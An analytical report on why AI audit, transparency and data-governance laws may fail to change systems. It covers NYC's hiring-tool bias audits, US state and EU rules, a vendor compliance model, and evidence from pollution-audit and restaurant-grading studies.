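# Limits of audit, transparency and data-governance rules as routes to responsible AI

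## What the rules ask of developers, and how a change in behaviour can be measured

Responsible AI is a loose name for the practices and rules that companies and governments use to try to keep AI systems safe, fair and working as intended. Since about 2022 the European Union and several US states and cities have turned parts of it into law. Most of these laws require a company to have its system examined, to publish information about it, or to keep its training data in order and on record. Few set a standard for the system itself, such as a maximum error rate. Lawmakers expect these duties to lead companies to build better systems, but for most of the laws nobody yet knows whether this happens.

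### Six instruments

An audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the company, though the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a British study of hiring audits, found no consensus on what makes an auditor independent. A common example is the bias audit, in which an employer that screens CVs with software hires an outside firm to compare how often the software passes men and women.

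In a transparency report, a developer publishes specified information about a model or its own practices. A company releasing a new chatbot, for instance, might list the dangerous abilities it tested for and the results. Data governance covers how a company obtains, checks, documents and uses training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the example of a logistics firm that tracks where the data for its routing models came from, restricts who can open it and reviews its quality before retraining.

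Besides these compliance instruments, there are three proactive ones, which companies can use before release without a legal duty to do so. Internal review is a company's own assessment of a project, whether or not the reviewers have the power to change or stop it. For example, a bank committee might compare a credit-scoring model's error rates across groups of customers before launch. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the company finds the faults before others do. Testers might pose as shoppers and try to get a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Organisational incentives are the budgets, bonuses, authority and job protections that determine whether staff gain or lose by acting on a fault. A product manager whose bonus depends only on the launch date has a reason not to fix a fault found late.

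The two groups overlap, because a law can require the proactive instruments too. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) shows that the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act both oblige platforms to assess their own risks, including those from algorithms, and that the EU act also requires an outside audit. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) to evaluate them, using their own staff or outsiders, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (CSIS, 2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of such laws. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at the companies that train the most capable models, which writes an organisational incentive into statute. Lawmakers sometimes move away from requiring proactive instruments,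 as when Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI law shifted from internal governance and impact assessments towards notices to consumers (Mondaq, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

### Developers and deployers

A developer builds or trains an AI system, and a deployer uses it on people. New York City's law on hiring tools makes the employer responsible for the audit, though the employer is a deployer that usually bought the software from someone else. The state laws on frontier models impose duties on developers.

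The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) binds both developers and deployers. A developer must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended and known harmful uses, its known limitations, the categories of training data "to the extent known", and instructions for monitoring and human review. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain what part the tool played and how to request further details, including the tool's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used. The deployer owes those details only to the extent that the developer has passed them on, and either company may withhold trade secrets if it gives notice. The details a rejected tenant or job applicant can get therefore depend on what the developer, with whom they have no dealings, chose to write down.

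### From a duty to a changed system

For a rule of this kind to change an AI system, it must first produce evidence, such as an audit result. Someone able to act on that evidence must then read it, and the company must face a consequence, perhaps a fine or a lost customer. Finally, the developer must change the system, or delay or cancel its release.

The evidence may never appear, or may be poor. Colorado's act exempts conversational tools that are not marketed or configured for important decisions about people, if an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. A paragraph in the terms of service therefore helps keep a product outside the law. Auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that getting data was their greatest obstacle. Agreed criteria may also be missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards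 that support the rules on high-risk AI, and that by October 2026 they had published one.

Evidence can also reach people who are poorly placed to act on it. A job applicant who finds a bias audit on an employer's website can do little except apply elsewhere. A regulator could do more if it has staff to read companies' filings. Companies may also redact their published safety frameworks, which set out how they test for severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

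Failing an audit or breaking a rule may have no consequence. New York City's law did not require employers to stop using a tool that an audit had found biased, which the Ada Lovelace Institute called a faulty "theory of change". In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030 the office must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where that is possible, according to the legislature's summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement is not binding. For consumers, the statement suggests that merely careless violations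 will go unpunished at first. In Illinois the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the audit duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Even a real consequence may leave the AI system unchanged. For example, an employer may stop using a biased tool while the developer keeps selling it to others. The developer may also rewrite its policies but keep the same model. This is symbolic compliance, which means meeting a rule through documents without changing the underlying practice.

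A developer that expects an audit may fix a fault before the auditor arrives. The public record then shows a clean audit and no penalty, much as it would if the law had done nothing. Some auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that New York City's law had led companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. They sell audits, which may bias their account, but a count of fines would miss the kind of effect they describe.

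### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a rule "works" can rest on very different observations:

- documents produced: how many audits, reports or policies exist;
- quality of the documents: whether they are accurate and specific enough for a reader to act on;
- changed development practice: a retrained model, a discarded dataset, a postponed release;
- changed outcomes for people: fewer wrongful rejections, fewer injuries, fewer leaks of private data.

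Most published figures concern the items at the top of this list. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, rose from 233 a year to 362. Far more people used AI in 2025, and the database depends on editors and on mostly English-language news, so the rise doesn't show that the policies failed. A second count, which the OECD compiles automatically from news in many languages, averaged 326 incidents a month in early 2026, a yearly pace more than ten times as high. Neither count measures how often AI does harm per use, which is the figure we would want.

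An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates how much the levels can differ. It sells software that ranks job applicants. In the year before an audit law takes effect, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the software, which selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women for interview. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, where equal rates would give 1. The main cause is that the software marks down career gaps, which more of the women have.

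After the law takes effect, Larkfield commissions an independent audit, publishes a forty-page transparency report, draws up an inventory of its training data and sets up a review board that meets monthly. It would get full marks on a count of documents, but their quality is middling. The report states the 0.70 ratio correctly, on page 31, and leaves out the career gaps. The engineers ship the same model. The next year another 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and again 300 men and 210 women get through. Larkfield has broken no rule and said nothing false. If it had removed the penalty for career gaps and so passed 270 women, the ratio would have risen to 0.90 and sixty more women would have had interviews. Whether employers then hired them would have to be measured separately.

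### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose Larkfield removes the penalty a year after the law. We can credit the law with the change only if we know what Larkfield would have done without it, and there is usually no comparison group to use. Frontier laws bind every covered company on the same day, and those companies are few. In May 2026, CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put three models, from two developers, above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. The true number is very likely higher, since some developers do not disclose their training compute, but it is still too small for statistical analysis. Comparing states does not help much either, because a company that releases one model everywhere gives users in Texas the same system as users in California.

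Companies also face pressures other than law, which makes a law's effect hard to isolate. In Stanford HAI's data, 36 per cent of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary management standard, as an influence on their responsible-AI practice, and 33 per cent named a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. A customer can insist on either even where no law does. The problem is worse for frontier models. Twenty leading companies had signed up to safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before any state required one, and CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A before-and-after comparison would attribute to those laws habits that companies already had. It could also miss a real effect, because a law may stop a company from dropping a safeguard when competition tightens, which would produce no visible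 change.

The companies that publish bias audits are not a representative sample. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers in New York City that had completed and published one. An employer with an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to decide that the law does not cover its software, so the average published result is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

Dividing duties between employers and developers also makes a change in behaviour harder to measure. The employer sees who gets an interview, while the developer knows what changed in the software. A researcher who has only the employer's audits cannot tell whether a change in results came from an improved model or a different pool of applicants.

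There has also been little time to measure changes in behaviour, since five of the ten sets of duties below had not begun to apply by early December 2026. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, partly because standards were lacking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing one core template. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates that duty to 2028. New York's starting date comes from the AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. CSIS gives January 2027 for California's SB 53, but the governor signed it in September 2025, and California bills ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 2026. California's separate rules on automated decisions, which Zweifel-Keegan's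 *A view from DC* (2026) compares with Colorado's, start on the same day as Colorado's act.

| Law | Who it covers | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Independent bias audit, with published results | July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Internal risk assessment and independent audit | August 2023 for the first platforms |
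| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation and copyright policy; for the most powerful models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers in areas such as hiring and credit | Risk management, data governance, documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
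| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to the public | Published summary of training data | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
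| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about people | Documentation to deployers; notice, explanation and human review for people | 1 January 2027 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law | Notice before use, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |

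## Why a firm can comply without changing: incentives and evidence from other industries

Larkfield, the invented company that broke no rule and shipped the same model, need not have acted in bad faith. It may have judged that repairing the model would cost more than leaving it alone. Whether that is true depends on who checks the company's documents and what happens when they find a fault. Researchers have measured the effects of both in other industries, once with a randomised experiment.

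### The firm's calculation

Suppose a company knows about a fault in its product. Let p be the chance that someone with the power to punish the company finds the fault and can prove it. Let F be the fine, L the sales and reputation the company would lose, and C the cost of changing the product. A company that cares only about money makes the change when

p × F + p × L > C

Whether to produce the documents is a separate and easier decision. A regulator can see from a website whether an audit exists, so a company that skips it will almost certainly be fined. If Larkfield's audit and reports cost $80,000 a year and the fine for omitting them is $200,000, Larkfield buys the audit. Removing the model's penalty for career gaps would cost another $500,000 in retraining, retesting and lost orders from employers who liked the old rankings. If Larkfield left the penalty in place, there would be a 10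 per cent chance of the fault coming to light, which would bring a $1 million fine and $1.5 million in lost sales. The expected loss is $250,000, half the cost of the repair, so Larkfield publishes its documents without changing the model.

| Case | Chance of detection | Fine | Lost sales | Expected loss | Worth a $500,000 repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $1m | $1.5m | $250,000 | No |
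| More detection | 25% | $1m | $1.5m | $625,000 | Yes |
| Triple the fine | 10% | $3m | $1.5m | $450,000 | No |
| Better auditor, active regulator | 40% | $1m | $1.5m | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Better auditor, passive regulator | 10% | $1m | $1.5m | $250,000 | No |
| More detection, but a court accepts the paperwork as a defence | 25% | none | $1.5m | $375,000 | No |

Raising the detection rate does more than raising the fine because it also makes the lost sales more likely. A detection rate just above 20 per cent would be enough to make Larkfield repair the model, while at the original 10 per cent the fine would have to exceed $3.5 million. The detection rate, p, depends on both the auditor and the regulator. In the starting case the auditor has a one-in-eight chance of finding the career-gap penalty and the regulator acts on four findings in five, so p is 10 per cent. If a better auditor found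 the penalty half the time, p would rise to 40 per cent with an equally active regulator, but would stay at 10 per cent if the regulator acted on only one finding in five.

Real managers vary more than this. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reviews how outsiders can influence companies' internal management. It describes Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which found "true believers" who went well beyond the law, laggards who resisted even their basic duties, and several types in between. The inequality best fits one of those middle types, the reluctant compliers.

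### How documents come to count as proof

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a court would accept paperwork in place of a repair. Three scholars have explained how regulators, courts and companies come to accept similar substitutes.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the underlying activity. Such an auditor would confirm that Larkfield's review board meets monthly and keeps minutes. The finding would be accurate, but the auditor would almost certainly miss the career-gap penalty. Auditing controls can be reasonable, because nobody can inspect every transaction in a large company and good controls do prevent faults. But somebody also has to test whether the controls work, and confirming that a board meets and keeps minutes doesn't test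 that.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but left employers' duties vague. Personnel departments responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they had any effect. Employers had in practice helped write the standard that courts applied to them. Much of the current discussion of symbolic compliance comes from this work. Edelman thought the structures could still have substance, because the staff of equal-opportunity offices sometimes took their purpose seriously and pressed for change.

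Ari Waldman, a law professor, extended the argument to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), drawing on interviews with privacy staff and engineers at technology companies. The companies had privacy officers, impact assessments and training courses, but the engineers who designed the products often had little to do with them. Such interviews are good evidence of how a privacy office can become disconnected from product design, though they don't show how common this is.

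Critics use the term "audit-washing" for a company taking credit for an AI audit too weak to find or correct problems. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think-tank paper from the German Marshall Fund, gives an example from privacy settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission. These settlements often require a company to get an outside assessment, which compares the company's conduct with its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against the company.

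A severe audit may have little more effect. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report calling its approach "too reactive and piecemeal". The company replied that it would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. In terms of the inequality, the auditors had supplied their part of p, but nobody had the power to supply the rest.

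### When the vendor controls the evidence

So far p has been a given number, but in practice an AI company influences it by deciding what outsiders can inspect. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, include this influence in a game-theoretic model with a vendor, a deployer and a regulator.

The vendor moves first. It chooses how auditable to make its system, t, and how much to do to reduce harm, e. The deployer sees both and buys the system if t reaches a floor that a procurement rule or certificate prescribes. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. Usable evidence appears with probability

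p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

so openness and monitoring both raise the chance of detection, with diminishing returns (α and β set how strongly). The regulator follows a fixed rule, and the vendor's expected penalty is λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ). Here λF is the scale of the penalty and Δ is the extra exposure that independent auditors create, over which the vendor has no control.

It follows that the vendor never goes above the floor. It already has the sale, and more openness would cost money and hand evidence to the regulator. Its effort to reduce harm settles at

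e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

up to a maximum of θ, where no harm remains. The k is the cost of reducing harm. H is the pressure that the vendor feels from its own disclosures and the deployer's monitoring. H is a little larger than p, because a safer product also leads the deployer to look less closely, which suits the vendor. Burnat and Davidson use the term proxy compliance for an outcome in which the vendor sits exactly at the floor and does less about harm than would be best for society.

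Switching costs make this worse because a deployer that has built its work around one vendor's model cannot credibly threaten to leave. Evidence of harm is therefore less useful to it, so it monitors less. In the paper's numerical example, the untreated risk is 0.6 and the floor is 0.2. Without an independent audit, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching costs are high and 0.27 when they are low. Adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero, and an audit exposure (Δ) of about 0.42 would be enough to do so at any level of switching costs.

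The paper's other two levers are compulsory incident reports, which give the regulator evidence from another source, and liability for the harm itself. Liability is attractive because, in principle, the vendor cannot reduce it by being less open. Actual liability law is weaker, since the EU's revised product liability rules still require a claimant to prove a defect, damage and causation.

A higher floor also helps. If the deployer is fully locked in and there is no independent audit, the example's formula gives an effort of 1 − exp(−0.2), or 0.18. Doubling the floor to 0.4 raises effort to 0.33, about the same as easy switching did. Documentation therefore reduces harm in this model, as long as it gives an enforcer something to use.

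The assumption that matters most, in my reading of the algebra's logic, is that deployers buy on auditability alone.

 

In Burnat and Davidson's model, buyers can see how much the vendor has done to reduce harm, but this doesn't affect whether they buy, so a vendor gains no customers by being safer. If some buyers rewarded safety, the gap would shrink. The model also has only one vendor and one period, which leaves out reputation, and everyone in it knows the size of the risk. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and offer their results as hypotheses to test. They add that an auditor who shares the client's interest in looking rigorous contributes little to Δ.

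### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

Most auditors have such an interest, because the company they audit chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company no longer does either.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly outside audit since 1996. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required samples.

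The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. They chose the auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

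Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent exceeded it when re-measured. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

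Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters.

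The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits raised p for every plant, but only the dirtiest faced penalties large enough to justify the cost of cleaning up.

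*Reported* pollution, meanwhile, rose by 0.10 standard deviations. Anyone who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had failed. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of American pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The same caution applies to counts of AI incidents and failed audits.

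The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-measured the pollution, and those known for leniency would still win clients if they were not assigned at random. They put the cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

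### Plans and grades

Some rules do not rely on an auditor. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks and write a plan, but lets the company decide what goes in it. The state laws on frontier AI take much the same approach by requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) examined 14 US states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants under the rules with changes elsewhere. The regulated plants cut their toxic releases more than comparable plants did (by nearly 60,000 pounds, according to Coglianese and Nash) and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

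Such rules seem to affect C, the cost side of the inequality. A manager who has to look for ways to use fewer chemicals may find some that save money, which nobody had a reason to look for before. But participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash report doubted that planning alone would lead to large investments.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the states chose to adopt their rules and the plants reported their own releases. Plants below a certain threshold don't have to report, so a small real reduction can make a plant's whole remaining release drop out of the figures. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research that includes Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller estimate that this may account for up to 40 per cent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts.

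Other management schemes have done less well. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme in 1998 and showed large improvements since 1992, but many of those came before the programme existed. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of such schemes range from clearly positive to none, and that firms may "go through the motions" without adequate incentives.

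Restaurant hygiene grades are a more famous example of successful disclosure to customers, but one with weaker evidence behind it. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that diners had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Officials and commentators in many other places cited the 20 per cent figure when arguing for their own grades.

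*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the reported 20 per cent fall in admissions did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The original method found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. It also relied on the assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, an apparent fall of about a quarter disappeared.

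Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found a large decline relative to central and northern California but an insignificant one relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Such a spillover could explain a shared fall after 1998, but not one that began four years earlier. The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that the improved designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions.

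Nobody in this exchange re-examined the rise in inspection scores, but scores depend on inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports grade inflation in San Diego and some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. The claim that diners react has better support. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert for the worst cases cut them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

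### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat's reform worked in a setting where plants neither chose nor paid their auditors and a second measurement could expose a false one. Plants also had reason to fear the regulator, since about a tenth of them had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Diners using Yelp saw the score while they were deciding where to eat and could easily go elsewhere, whereas someone turned down by a hiring tool has no such choice.

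The second measurement is the hardest of these to copy. Two engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that an auditor was careless or dishonest. Two teams testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack may get different results because one had more time or thought of better prompts. Paying auditors for accuracy makes little sense until there is an agreed way to judge it. Audits of hiring tools are closer to the Gujarat case, because a second auditor can recompute a ratio of selection rates from the same records, provided both auditors agree on which applicants to count.

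Access to evidence is also different for AI. The Gujarat regulator could send someone to sample the wastewater leaving a plant. The records that would show how an AI system behaves usually stay with the developer or deployer, so a re-checker needs their cooperation or a legal right to see them.

The market for auditors matters too. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms served a few hundred plants, most of them in textiles, and an auditor could audit a plant in three one-day visits. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and an auditor may need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must first learn a client's books. That would suit AI, but it would also give auditor and developer more time to grow close.

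Stavins and Miller report a model in which planning rules are most cost-effective when companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure and the regulator would need a lot of information to set a standard itself. Much of AI meets these conditions. But Bennear could detect an effect only because the plants also had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released. Frontier developers will have to write plans for catastrophes that have not happened, and they have no comparable figure to show whether the plans make those catastrophes less likely.

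## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

For hiring software, a comparable figure is easy to define, because an employer's records show who applied and who advanced. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers publish such a figure and hire an outsider to calculate it. The city council passed the requirement as Local Law 144 in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

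### From the definition to the fine

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. The city's rules define this second condition narrowly. An employer meets it by relying on the output alone, by giving it more weight than any other criterion, or by using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law therefore does not cover a recruiter who gives equal weight to the software's score and an applicant's work history.

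Each employer decides whether it meets this test, and the law gives nobody else a formal way to challenge that decision. Because the test covers the employer's procedures as well as the software, one employer may need an audit while another using the same model does not. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant part in the decision.

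A covered employer may use the tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The vendor often supplies the evidence for the audit. In one example from the rules, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor hiring records from several employers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Companies still choose their own auditors, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

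Auditors are supposed to use historical data, which are records of the tool's real use. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' records, but one that has used it must add its own. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain where that data came from.

The employer must post the summary in the jobs section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. This notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

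The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law is unclear on whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

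A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a retailer's software screens 500 men and 500 women, and passes 250 men and 220 women. The selection rates are 50 per cent for men and 44 per cent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88.

Some tools score applicants without passing or rejecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, but the ten highest scorers could still all be men. An employer that interviewed only those ten would interview no women.

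The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a guideline called the four-fifths rule. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and it works badly for small groups. In one of the department's sample audits, the tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Passing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city's rules let auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

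Local Law 144 uses the ratio without the threshold, so no result, however unequal, breaks this law. In the department's rules, a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and nothing in the rules would require the employer to respond. The employer might still lose a lawsuit under other discrimination laws, but that would have been true without the audit. Early press coverage often missed that the law sets no threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes one outlet as reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

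### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor has to publish the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the impact ratios. If another 300 people applied to the retailer without stating their sex, the published impact ratio for women would still be 0.88.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such a figure could be from the truth. Let *a* be the number of known women who applied, *s* the number of them who passed, and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex. If all the unknown applicants were women, the women's true selection rate would lie between

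s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure is the rate if none of the unknown applicants passed, and the upper figure is the rate if all of them did. Dividing each by the men's rate of 50 per cent gives the range for the impact ratio.

| Assumption about the 300 unknown applicants | Women who applied | Women who passed | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 500 | 220 | 44% | 0.88 |
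| All women, none passed | 800 | 220 | 27.5% | 0.55 |
| All women, all passed | 800 | 520 | 65% | 1.30 |
| 200 women, of whom 56 passed; 100 men, of whom 50 passed | 700 | 276 | 39.4% | 0.79 |

The second and third rows are the extremes, and neither is likely. In the last row, which is less extreme, women who did not state their sex have a lower pass rate (28 per cent) than women who did, and that difference alone takes the ratio below 0.8.

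### Null compliance

Employers were slow to publish audit results. About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies.

In the following months, Wright and colleagues organised a much larger search, in which 155 students looked at employers' websites as job seekers would. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city when a student visited, and these had posted 14 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 12 notices (about 4 per cent). The students spent at most half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct mistakes.

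The study cannot establish whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may have decided that its managers give the software too little weight for the law to apply, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. It may also have violated the law, for example by using a covered tool while still looking for an auditor, or by having an audit done and keeping the result private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

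The department has the same difficulty when it looks at a website. Larkfield bought its audit because a regulator could see at once whether one existed, but that incentive is much weaker in New York. Publishing an audit is also risky, because a poor ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues argue that employers therefore have a strong reason not to find out, or not to reveal, how their tools treat different groups.

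### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy.

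Few large employers had put anything on the public record. The reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many companies violated it.

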